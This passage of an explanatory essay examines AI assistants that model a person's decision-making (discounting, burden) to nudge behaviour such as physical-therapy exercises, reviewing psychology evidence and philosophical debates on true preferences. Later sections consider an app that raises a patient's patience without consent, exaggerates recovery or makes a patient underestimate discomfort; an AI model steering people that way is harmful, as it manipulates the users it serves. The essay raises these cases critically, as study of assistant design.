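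The first two rows differ by a swap of the robot's list and the person's. If the person would make the same choice from either list, this swap turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if such swaps are equally likely in both directions. They recommend that designers err on the side of a long list, because this makes the case in the bottom row less likely. But a long list still did some harm when the best option was one the person didn't have, as with the peanuts. A patient who doesn't know that the clinic offers video appointments has not rejected them, so an app could ask whether the patient knew.

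The researchers drew most of these lists at random, but they based one more on the plausible human habit of considering only routes that end at the place labelled "goal". The simulated person therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67. A single small misunderstanding of what people consider can matter, though one example can't show how often.

### What language models expect of people

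Designers of the systems described so far choose a model of the person explicitly. A language model assistant picks up its expectations about people from training, so researchers have to test what they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. A perfectly rational player who cares only about average winnings would always pick the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability.

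People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the choices themselves. Predictions from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model tested, correlated at 0.57 with the rule, and larger models generally had higher correlations. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people had been.

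Liu and colleagues also tested reward inference by asking language models which of two choices between sets of sweets was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with a rational model's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87. So both people and language models tend to read other people's choices as rational, which may be one reason a model's picture of human behaviour seems convincing.

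This suggests that an assistant built on such a model might infer that a patient who skips exercises doesn't want to do them. The evidence is indirect, because neither task involved waiting or temptation. People don't always assume that someone prefers what they choose. When Evans and colleagues showed people someone who kept giving in to donuts on the way to a vegetarian café, about half judged that the person preferred the café. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a language model makes the same allowance for temptation.

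Another test uses a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, everyone chooses 0. Real players choose much higher numbers. If the others average 30, the winning number is about 20, and a player who chooses 2 has overestimated the others' reasoning. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave language models from 2024 descriptions of opponents from earlier experiments with people. The models adjusted their numbers to the opponents, but all except Llama typically chose lower numbers than the human players had.

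The published version of the study included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. It reached the same conclusion. The models often lose by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a different game in which language models reasoned less deeply than people, so the pattern doesn't hold for all strategic games.

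These models are several generations older than the strongest ones of December 2026. Work from 2026 mostly measures newer models' own choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), leading reasoning models chose between gambles almost like a rational maximiser, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that turning on a model's reasoning made its choices follow expected value more closely. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like, while the advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally. A model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't, so these results don't show how the newest models would predict a patient's choices.

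Training a language model on records of human choices might improve its model of people, but the improvement may not carry over to new situations. Earlier researchers had some success with this approach on the same collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues used. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur, a family of models trained on human behaviour in psychology experiments, in a task where players gather clues before making a final choice. The Centaur models performed near chance and behaved very differently from people. An assistant trained on how people gamble could therefore still misjudge why patient E rests.

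## Does the model hold for real people?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people. BMRL can help a real patient only if people do fail to act on their goals, if the parameters describe something real and fairly lasting about them, and if changing a parameter changes what they do. There is good evidence that people fail to act on their goals, weaker evidence for the parameters, and even less evidence that changing a parameter affects daily life.

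### How wide is the gap?

People who intend to exercise more tend to do so, but intention is only a moderate predictor of exercise. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise. At that correlation, about 63 per cent of people with above-average intentions exercise more than average, compared with 50 per cent if intentions made no difference. Nearly half of those who intend to be physically active do less than they intended.

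A correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour, because people who already exercise may intend to carry on. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to receive a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ) and improved behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than 75 per cent of the comparison group on intentions, but higher than only 64 per cent on behaviour.

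Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report two later estimates.

| Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviours (Webb and Sheeran) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 11 on physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 25 on physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The drop from intention to behaviour may be partly an artefact of how the reviews selected experiments. They included only those in which intentions changed significantly, which favours experiments where luck exaggerated the change. But some of the improvement in behaviour probably didn't come from intentions. In 15 further experiments that barely affected intentions, behaviour still improved by 0.20.

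None of this identifies the cause of the gap. Conner and Norman's review includes several possible causes that the chainworld leaves out, one of which is that intentions change. In one study, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with unstable ones. A patient whose intention fades between January and March may have changed their mind, but an assistant that treats the January goal as fixed will look for a faulty parameter.

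Competing goals also weakened the link between intention and physical activity in six of nine tests. The link between intention and health behaviour is weaker among people in deprived circumstances too, possibly because the same goal takes more of their time, money and effort. If a patient skips therapy because the clinic is two bus rides away, the assistant could record this as a high burden and be right in a sense, but offering the patient a badge wouldn't shorten the journey.

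### Do short-sighted people exercise less?

People who discount delayed money more steeply tend to be less physically active, but only slightly. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,782 people and found a correlation of −0.155 between the two. Discounting therefore accounts for about 2.4 per cent of the variation in activity. Among people who discount more steeply than average, about 55 per cent exercise less than average, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. The correlation also varies between groups. Tan and colleagues estimate that in a new group it could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.07, so in some groups there may be no link.

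Other behaviours give similar results. Tan and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found correlations with discounting of 0.14 for addictive behaviour, 0.22 for gambling and 0.08 for cannabis use. The link with smoking is stronger. A meta-analysis cited by Story and colleagues found that smokers and non-smokers differ in their discounting by 0.57 standard deviations.

Poor measurement may hide part of the effect. Nearly all the studies of exercise relied on people's own reports of their activity. The one that used motion sensors, with about 80 people at risk of diabetes, found somewhat stronger correlations of −0.22 and −0.27, depending on the size of the reward in the questions. Questions about exercise may not predict exercise any better than questions about money do. In a study of fewer than 70 young people, the correlation with activity was −0.17 for choices about money, −0.23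 for food and only −0.02 for exercise. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance.

Story and colleagues found something similar for health. How steeply people discount money only weakly predicts how steeply they discount their own future health, and the money questions predict behaviour better than the health questions do. One study asked people about a parking fine and a flu-like illness, each of which could come sooner or later, and then offered them a free flu vaccination. Of those who didn't discount the fine, 45 per cent accepted, compared with 29 per cent of those who did. Whether they discounted the illness made no difference. If people declined the vaccine because they cared little about their future health, one would expect the illness question to predict acceptance better than the fine question. Answers to the money questions may instead reflect something that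 tends to accompany unhealthy behaviour, such as the influence of friends.

Some people's choices about health don't fit any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In most of the studies that Story and colleagues reviewed, between 3 and 10 per cent of people preferred to have an illness sooner rather than later. Many people also choose to get unavoidable pain over with, because waiting for it is unpleasant. A planner with a γ below 1 would always put such pain off. An assistant that fitted γ to these people's answers would get a value above 1, which the model doesn't allow.

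The more serious problem for an assistant is that a real difference between groups may do little to help predict what one person will do. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) gave time-preference tests to 181 users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The tests gave fairly consistent results when people repeated them, and their associations with behaviour resembled those in earlier research, but they failed to predict individuals' behaviour. A therapist who used such a test to decide which patients needed help with short-sightedness would often choose the wrong ones.

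### Is a person's discount rate stable?

How much a person discounts delayed rewards is moderately stable over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) combined 30 publications in which people took a discounting test at least twice, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the results. At that correlation, about a quarter of people would move from one side of the average to the other between tests. Results agreed most for adults, for choices about money and for tests less than a month apart. On average, people didn't become noticeably more or less patient.

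Effort discounting, the nearest laboratory equivalent of the burden, seems to be about as stable as delay discounting. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, participants took the same tests three times. The correlations between sessions ranged from 0.43 to 0.73 for effort and from 0.52 to 0.59 for delay. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* measured delay discounting by phone in the daily lives of 97 people. The correlation between the study's two phases was 0.66 when people chose a length of delay and 0.41 when they chose an amount of money.

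Measurement error doesn't explain why discounting is only weakly correlated with exercise. If a discounting test has a reliability of 0.67, a perfect test would raise the correlation from 0.155 to only about 0.19. Errors in the reports of exercise could also lower the measured correlation a little.

These figures don't show how much a patient's γ varies from day to day, which matters a great deal for BMRL. In simulations, the chainworld assistant kept its lead when γ varied by up to 0.1 but lost it when γ varied by up to 0.5. A retest correlation can't show which case is closer to real life, because it falls both when people change and when the test is inaccurate.

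### Do fitted parameters carry over between tasks?

An assistant could do without a questionnaire and fit the parameters to the patient's own behaviour. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether parameters fitted in this way describe the person or only the task. Their 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, played three learning games in one session:

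- In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading.
- In the box game, players looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the right box changed without warning.
- In the picture game, players learned which of three buttons went with each picture, with two to five pictures to remember at a time.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to each person's choices in each game. One of its parameters, the learning rate, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how far a single result changes the player's expectations. The same people played each game, but their average learning rate after a success was 0.22 in the butterfly game, 0.77 in the box game and 0.07 in the picture game. Learning rates differed more between games than between players. A high rate makes sense in the box game, because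 players should revise their expectations quickly when the right box keeps changing.

A parameter could still be a trait if the same people had high values in every game. The next table shows how well a player's value in one game predicted their value in another, after allowing for age. An entry of 0 means the first value didn't predict the second at all. A dash means the model fitted to one of the games fixed that parameter or didn't include it.

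| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning from success | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning from failure | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

The only statistically significant values were the four for decision noise and learning from success in the two columns that include the butterfly game. These two parameters therefore carried over to some extent, but only between the more similar games. Eckstein and colleagues also simulated players with the same parameters in all three games. The method detected the similarity, so it would probably have detected a stronger similarity in the real players if there had been one.

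None of the games involved delayed rewards or effort, so this isn't direct evidence about γ or the burden. But decision noise is also a parameter in BMRL, and in these games it was associated with missed turns, slow responses and poor performance. If an assistant infers that a patient's decisions are noisy, the patient may have stopped paying attention.

BMRL can still work if its parameters partly reflect the task, because the assistant fits and uses them in the same task. A γ of 0.4 fitted to shoulder exercises might predict well how this patient will respond to messages about shoulder exercises. But Nofshin also wants researchers to learn about psychological traits from the parameters, and Eckstein and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that they can. A therapist shouldn't conclude from the app's estimate that the patient is short-sighted in general.

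### Does imagining the future change what people do?

One way to raise γ is episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine events in their own future. Psychologists have tested it more directly than most other ways. *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2022) combined 174 results from 48 articles. Imagining the future shifted choices towards the long term by 0.44 standard deviations, and the effect remained after correcting for unpublished null results. It was larger when the imagined event was positive, vivid and connected with the delayed reward. For a shoulder patient, picturing a game of tennis next summer should therefore work better than picturing a friend's wedding. The effect was also larger in groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity, which is encouraging for BMRL because these groups should need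 the help most.

Much of this research measures what people choose on a test. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019) found in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* that episodic future thinking reduced discounting in 20 of 24 experiments, but only five of them also tested behaviour.

The studies that do look at behaviour are mostly about food. According to *Episodic future thinking in type 2 diabetes*, people who imagined their future ate fewer calories in the laboratory and in everyday settings, and mothers who did so bought fewer calories at the grocery shop. The article also reports that the method reduced drinking and helped adults with type 2 diabetes take their medication, but that adding it to at least one clinical programme was less successful. A review, *It will be worth it, in the end*, highlights an experiment in which people consumed fewer calories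 in a food court. Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, reached a favourable conclusion about using the method with people with higher weight.

A meal is one decision, often made soon after the imagining, whereas a course of physical therapy takes dozens of decisions over months. Two longer trials come closer to that. One, State University of New York at Buffalo's *Weight Loss for Prediabetes Using Episodic Future Thinking*, randomly assigned 71 people with raised blood sugar to a weight-control programme with episodic future thinking or to one matched for attention and technology. *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* reports that after six months, the training reduced discounting when people were cued to imagine the future. It also did so without a cue, though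 that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). If that effect is real, training can keep working after the cue is gone, whereas BMRL assumes that a message's effect is gone by the next step.

The other trial was entirely remote and lasted 24 weeks. Its registration, *Episodic future thinking to improve management of type 2 diabetes*, describes prompts three times a day, with diet and exercise support for everyone. The 46 people who practised imagining their future came to discount less steeply than the 44 in the control group. Overall, they did not lose more weight or lower their blood sugar more, but a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also engaged less with the imagining exercise as the weeks went by, as one would expect if people get used to repeated messages.

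A rough calculation suggests that the benefit would be modest. Suppose imagining the future reduces discounting by 0.44 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of 0.155 between discounting and activity is causal. Activity would then rise by 0.44 × 0.155, or about 0.07 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 6,000 people to detect that reliably. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a questionnaire about money is a poor measure of how much weight a patient gives the future when deciding whether to be active. Still, an improvement on a discounting test is no reason to expect a large change in behaviour.

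Designers also have to choose a version of the method. In *Putting prospection into practice*, Brown and Stein (2022) found that researchers differ considerably in how they get people to imagine the future, and called for more work before clinics adopt the method.

### Averages and matched help

A small average effect would not refute BMRL. In the chainworld, the message that gets patient A to complete a session three steps from the goal has no effect at one, two or four steps. If patients like A were spread evenly over those four positions, the message would change what a quarter of them did that day. It would look weak in a trial that sent it to everyone, even though it determined whether some patients completed their session.

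The model therefore needs a different test, in which researchers estimate each patient's parameters and then randomly give the patient either the intervention the model recommends or another one. If the recommended intervention worked no better than the alternative, the diagnosis would be no use for choosing a treatment, even if both interventions helped.

There are hints that people's parameters affect which interventions work for them. Besides the larger effect of episodic future thinking in impulsive groups, Tan and colleagues cite a study in which immediate rewards increased physical activity more among people who discounted steeply. In BMRL's terms, these rewards act on the burden but work best for people with a low γ. This fits Nofshin and colleagues' point that the best intervention doesn't always target the faulty parameter. It also makes it harder to infer which parameter is faulty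 from which intervention works.

### Making the behaviour pleasanter

The evidence for acting on the burden is closer to everyday behaviour. Conner and Norman distinguish how healthy or useful people think a behaviour is from how pleasant they think it is. When researchers use both beliefs to predict *changes* in behaviour, only pleasantness is a significant predictor (a partial correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the other belief). Whether a patient minds doing the exercises may therefore matter more than whether the patient believes they are good for the shoulder.

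Interventions can change these feelings. Conner and Norman describe a meta-analysis of 32 studies of physical activity in which interventions improved how people felt about exercise by 0.43 standard deviations. In the 14 studies that also measured activity afterwards, it rose by 0.38. The more an intervention improved people's feelings, the more active they became.

The match with BMRL is imperfect, because these feelings include expected enjoyment as well as discomfort, and the interventions may also have changed other things, such as people's confidence. Still, a designer choosing a first intervention for an exercise app has more reason to make the sessions more pleasant than to make patients more far-sighted. Ankile and colleagues' behaviour maps suggested starting with γ, but those maps didn't include the burden.

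### Apps with and without a model of the person

HeartSteps, a walking app, learns when and how to help without a model of the user's decisions. Nofshin cites it as an example of an assistant whose reward is tied directly to the behaviour, here the number of steps. Such an app can learn that suggestions work better at lunchtime than at six in the evening without representing why.

CalFit, a fitness app developed by Zhou, Mintz and colleagues, plans each day's step goal with a model of the user. In the model, people weigh the effort of walking against the satisfaction of meeting a goal, and the app estimates that balance from their past steps. It can therefore predict how someone will respond to a goal it has never set. CalFit resembles BMRL more closely than HeartSteps does, but according to Nofshin, earlier work of this kind acted only on people's rewards or states, while BMRL can act on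 any parameter that is causing the problem.

Clinical success alone can't show which approach is better. *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (2025) compared usual care with a package of sensors, AI and coaching in a randomised trial. Patients given the package had better blood sugar, lost more weight and needed much less medication. These results matter far more to them than a change on a discounting test. But because they received everything together, the trial can't separate the software's effect from the coaching's, and it didn't test a model of how patients decide. The SAHELI trial of phone calls in India came closer to isolating the software, since two of its groups differed only in how the system had learned whom to call.

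### Where BMRL stands

Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge nobody has verified that the chainworld is psychologically accurate. Nofshin's study of language learners was still under way in 2025. Language learning suits a test of BMRL because the effort comes long before the reward and learners are easy to recruit.

The study's conclusions depend on what the BMRL assistant is compared with. If learners with the assistant study more than learners without one, the messages helped, but ordinary reminders might have worked as well. To show that the model of the person helps, the assistant would have to beat one that sends the same number of messages at random. To show that it found the right parameter, it would also have to beat one that sends messages at the same moments but chooses their type at random.

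Physical therapy would need its own trial even then, because the exercises hurt and studying vocabulary doesn't.

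## Who is to say that the parameter is wrong and not the goal?

Patients A and B both quit their exercises when they are five steps from a healed shoulder. A is short-sighted, and B finds the exercises very unpleasant. One way to judge whether they are right to quit is to add up everything each would feel, without discounting any of it.

| Patient, five steps from the goal | Finishing | Quitting |
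|---|---|---|
| A, with A's own γ of 0.5 | −1.63 | 0.5 |
| A, without discounting | 5 | 1 |
| B, with B's own γ of 0.9 | −6.38 | 0.9 |
| B, without discounting | −5 | 1 |
| B, with γ = 0.9, if sessions really feel like −1 | 1.81 | 0.9 |

Without discounting, A would do better to finish, and a γ of about 0.86 would be enough to get A started. B would do worse by finishing, because five sessions at −3 each outweigh a goal worth 10. If the sessions really are that unpleasant, B is right to stop.

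B might also expect the sessions to feel worse than they would. In that case, B is wrong to quit and would carry on if the expectation were accurate. But B skips the exercises either way, so behaviour alone can't show whether B has misjudged the burden.

Leaving out discounting is also a value judgment. It implies that a healed shoulder next month should count as much as one today, and a short-sighted person might reject that.

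### Trusting what people say

BMRL evaluates a person's decision problem against their stated goal. This standard is attractive because it comes from the patient and doesn't depend on the behaviour it is used to judge. If someone has said for months that they want a healed shoulder, and keeps booking appointments, it would be presumptuous to tell them they don't want it just because they skip the exercises.

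But by this standard, B is as maladapted as A. "I want my shoulder healed" states a goal but not what B would give up for it. B can mean it and still not want a healed shoulder if it takes five miserable sessions.

The standard also does badly when someone states a goal to please a doctor. Suppose a patient can already do everything they care about, but when a surgeon asks whether they want full movement back, they say yes because the surgeon obviously expects it. An assistant that believes the answer will look for a faulty parameter and find one, because a low γ or a high burden would explain the skipped sessions. Each further skipped session will then seem to confirm that the parameter is wrong.

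### Trusting what people choose

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied this approach to people who keep taking something harmful. In their model, past smoking makes a given amount of smoking less satisfying but increases the desire for the next cigarette. The smoker foresees this and chooses the lifetime plan with the highest discounted value. Becker and Murphy call smokers rational if they carry out such a plan consistently, however heavily they discount the future. Short-sighted people are more likely to become addicted to harmful things, but by this definition they aren't making a mistake.

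Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits large enough to outweigh the short-term drawbacks. By the same reasoning, patient A would do the exercises if they were more pleasant or worked faster, and there is nothing wrong with A's γ.

This approach protects people from experts who think they know better. There is also evidence that even addicts consider the future. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the 1964 Surgeon General's report and later health information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent after 11 years. Smoking also fell by more than a third among men in their early twenties, for whom most of the harm was decades away. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier statistical support for the theory was fragile,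 but in its own test, people smoked less once a state had passed a tax rise, even before the tax took effect.

These findings show that smokers look ahead, but not that they follow a consistent plan, because a present-biased person can look ahead too. Consider a smoker who throws away a half-full packet every night, buys another every morning and regrets it. A consistent planner who expected to want cigarettes in the morning would keep the packet. Becker and Murphy can explain failed attempts to quit as experiments with less painful methods, and an addict's unhappiness as the result of events such as a divorce. Neither explanation covers why someone would pay to put cigarettes out of their own reach.

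Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether someone who largely ignores the future should count as rational. They point out that a person with few years left may act as if they discounted the future heavily, even if they care equally about every year they expect to have.

### When circumstances justify impatience

Heavy discounting may be a reasonable response to an uncertain future. In *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, Pepper and Nettle (2017) ask why poorer people tend to save less, smoke more and exercise less. Saving, not smoking and exercising all mean giving up something now for a later benefit. Pepper and Nettle argue that poverty gives people less control over whether the benefit will arrive. For example, someone who can't afford to leave a violent neighbourhood may not live long enough to gain from quitting smoking. They therefore see short-sighted behaviour as appropriate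 to the circumstances rather than a sign of weak willpower.

They cite research in which people on low incomes had higher death rates even after allowing for unhealthy behaviour. They also cite a mathematical model in which small increases in uncontrollable mortality, at rates of 1 to 3 per cent, markedly changed how much effort people should put into their health.

Suppose patient A discounts only because every step towards the goal carries a risk of losing everything that comes later. Five steps from the goal, A should exercise if the risk is 10 per cent per step and quit if it is 15 per cent. A γ of 0.5 would mean a risk of 50 per cent per step. The risk of dying over a few sessions is far lower, even in a violent neighbourhood. The risk of losing health insurance or a lift to the clinic is a more plausible reason for A to doubt that the treatment will bring any benefit. Pepper and Nettle's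 argument about mortality is therefore stronger for smoking, where many of the benefits of quitting come decades later, than for a short course of exercises.

The danger also has to be real. Daly, Ramos and Perry (2017), in a commentary also titled *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, object that people's ideas of the local risk of death can be too distorted for their behaviour to be appropriate. They add that poor people are sometimes eager to educate their children, which doesn't fit a general focus on the present.

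A smoker in a dangerous district may think they have a one-in-five chance of dying violently this year, when the true chance is one in a thousand. If that belief is their reason for smoking, they are making a mistake, and accurate information might help them. If the danger is as great as they think, making them more patient would mean asking them to give something up for a future they may not have. Even then, a choice that suits their circumstances may still leave them badly off.

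In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by treating impatience as a question of how to use time. They consider a person or animal that repeatedly chooses between activities and wants the most reward per unit of time overall.

Suppose one activity brings a reward of 2 after one hour, and another brings 5 after four hours. If the choice comes round again at once, the quick activity earns 2 per hour and the slow one 1.25, so impatience is right. If five idle hours follow either activity, the quick one earns 2/6 = 0.33 per hour and the slow one 5/9 = 0.56, so it is better to wait. With T idle hours between choices, a reward r that takes t hours is worth the same as an immediate reward of

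r / (1 + t/T).

This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T. A pattern that looks like a bias can therefore come from using time well.

People and animals still choose the smaller, earlier reward too often in experiments of this kind. Sutlief and colleagues think this is probably because the subjects give too little weight to time spent outside the activity. Someone who ignored the five idle hours would compare 2 per hour with 1.25 and wrongly choose the quick activity. They care enough about the future but might need a better sense of how they spend their time. The analysis doesn't apply directly to patient A, because it concerns recurring choices and a shoulder needs to heal only once.

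### Is there a rational person inside?

To say that patient A's γ is too low, we need some idea of what it should be. Many behavioural economists would take A's true preferences to be the ones A would have acted on without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person by faulty psychology. They see no psychological basis for such an agent.

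They start with pairs of inconsistent choices in which neither choice is clearly the mistake. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. In another, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day when they chose seems a poor reason to prefer one snack to another, but that doesn't tell us whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the better choice.

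Infante and colleagues then ask whether perfect reasoning would settle the matter. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which option is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed preference, but it would be arbitrary, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

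Patient A is an even harder case for this approach. A BMRL patient already plans perfectly, so removing A's errors of reasoning would leave γ at 0.5. Infante and colleagues also warn against assuming that a parameter measures an error just because it differs from its value in a standard model. We would make this mistake with the undiscounted comparison if we set A's γ to 1 and called the result what A really wants.

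Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest use of such models. A doctor who has to decide for a patient can turn the patient's inconsistent answers into a consistent set of preferences, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered the patient's true preferences. They call this *regularisation*. An assistant could likewise use a γ of 0.9 as a working assumption that the patient may reject.

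Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. The defense rests on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This avoids the psychological objection, because people can fail to be consistent without having a consistent inner self. But when patient D plans on Monday to exercise on Thursday and then watches a film instead, consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two choices D should give up.

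The objection to true preferences is weaker when a person can be wrong about a fact. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. B's forecast of how the sessions will feel could be wrong in a similar way.

### When a person's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, had already proposed a way to judge what is better for people without looking for hidden preferences. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the choice between them changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as the time of the decision, neither counts as better.

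By this rule, neither the exercises nor the film is better for patient D. Bernheim and Rangel explain that one could trust Monday's choice because D is far from temptation, or Thursday's because D fully appreciates the film only then. Asking D on Sunday which choice should count wouldn't settle this, because D is far from temptation then too.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to set aside a choice if the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking one or wrongly predicting a consequence. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that rests on such a misunderstanding and conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand the options.

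Under this definition, smoking can count as a mistake for a smoker who regrets it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for learning which cues predict a reward. The choices addicts make around those cues therefore rest on bad information, and the choices they make away from them, such as a commitment to quit, are a better guide to what they want. The argument depends on the neuroscience, since regret alone wouldn't show which choice to set aside.

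The definition also changes how patients A and B compare. Without discounting, A seemed wrong to quit and B seemed right. But if B tried a few sessions, found them bearable and chose to continue, B's earlier refusal would count as a mistake. A's refusal is not a mistake if A understands everything and simply cares little about the future. It would be open to question only if A's low γ reflected a failure of attention or memory, such as not thinking about the healed shoulder when deciding whether to exercise.

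This test is more demanding than BMRL's, and it gives no weight to a goal stated to please a doctor, because stating a goal isn't the same as choosing it. But the test is often inconclusive. If D understands both options and still changes their mind, an assistant can't use the test to decide whether to help D exercise.

### Is it acceptable to change someone's patience?

Nofshin and colleagues limit BMRL to people who already have a long-term goal, and say that the assistant must not change that goal. They also say that the assistant must not manipulate the person and that designers should consider whether it treats different groups fairly. They don't define manipulation or explain how to check that an assistant meets these conditions.

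Raising patient A's γ leaves the value of a healed shoulder unchanged, so in a narrow sense it doesn't change A's goal. But γ also affects how much A values everything else in the future, so raising it can change which goal A pursues even when the value of each goal stays the same. Suppose A is three steps from a healed shoulder and could spend the exercise time studying for a qualification worth 30, which takes ten steps and carries no burden. If the assistant's message raises γ to 0.7, the exercises are worth 1.24 and studying 0.85, so A exercises. If a stronger message raises γ to 0.9, the exercises are worth 4.58 and studying 10.46, so A studies instead.

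Asking for A's consent doesn't solve the problem, because A's answer depends on their γ when the assistant asks. With γ = 0.5 and five steps to go, A prefers quitting and would refuse a message that led to finishing, but with γ = 0.9 A would prefer finishing and be glad of the message. A wouldn't have agreed earlier either, because A discounts at a constant rate. A person in a chainworld who understands what the message does therefore never wants the assistant to raise their γ.

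Real people do install apps to help them keep to their plans. Some may just want the exercises to be more bearable, but others are probably more like D, who would ask on Monday for help on Thursday. The case for raising γ is stronger for the second group, because at least one of their own choices supports it. This is awkward for BMRL, because the chainworld model excludes the people who have the clearest reason to want this kind of help.

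Whether raising γ is manipulative depends on how the assistant does it. Infante and colleagues discuss Hausman and Welch's distinction between rational persuasion and using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. If A forgets the benefits of the exercises, asking A to picture a realistic recovery is close to a reminder. If the app exaggerates the recovery or hides why it is asking, that is closer to steering. The app would be fairer if it also asked A to picture the remaining sessions and accepted A's decision to quit.

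Infante and colleagues object that this distinction again assumes an inner agent whose will can be separated from the person's psychology. A designer could avoid that assumption by asking whether the message is true and whether it would still work if the patient knew its purpose.

Pepper and Nettle's work makes the fairness condition harder to meet. If low γ is more common among poorer people, an app that treats it as a fault will try to change poorer patients more often than richer ones. Some of those poorer patients will have good reason to doubt that the later reward will come.

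Making the sessions more pleasant avoids many of these difficulties, because both A and B would welcome it with the γ they already have. But the improvement has to be real. With five steps to go, B would start if the burden seemed to be 1.2 per session, since pursuing the goal would then be worth 0.99 and quitting 0.9. If the app only made B underestimate the burden before each session, B would go through 15 units of discomfort for a goal worth 10.

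## What should the assistant do when it may be wrong about the person?

A patient three steps from a healed shoulder is about to skip today's exercises. The assistant can't tell whether this is patient A, who is short-sighted, or patient B, who finds the sessions very unpleasant. If the patient is B, the assistant also can't tell whether the sessions are as bad as B expects. The assistant has five possible responses, and each depends on different facts.

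| Response | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Change the person's parameter | The parameter is at fault, a message can shift it far enough, and the person would accept the shift |
| Change the task or its rewards | Someone can change the task, and finishing then becomes worthwhile to the person |
| Correct a belief | The person is wrong, the assistant is right, and the person believes the correction |
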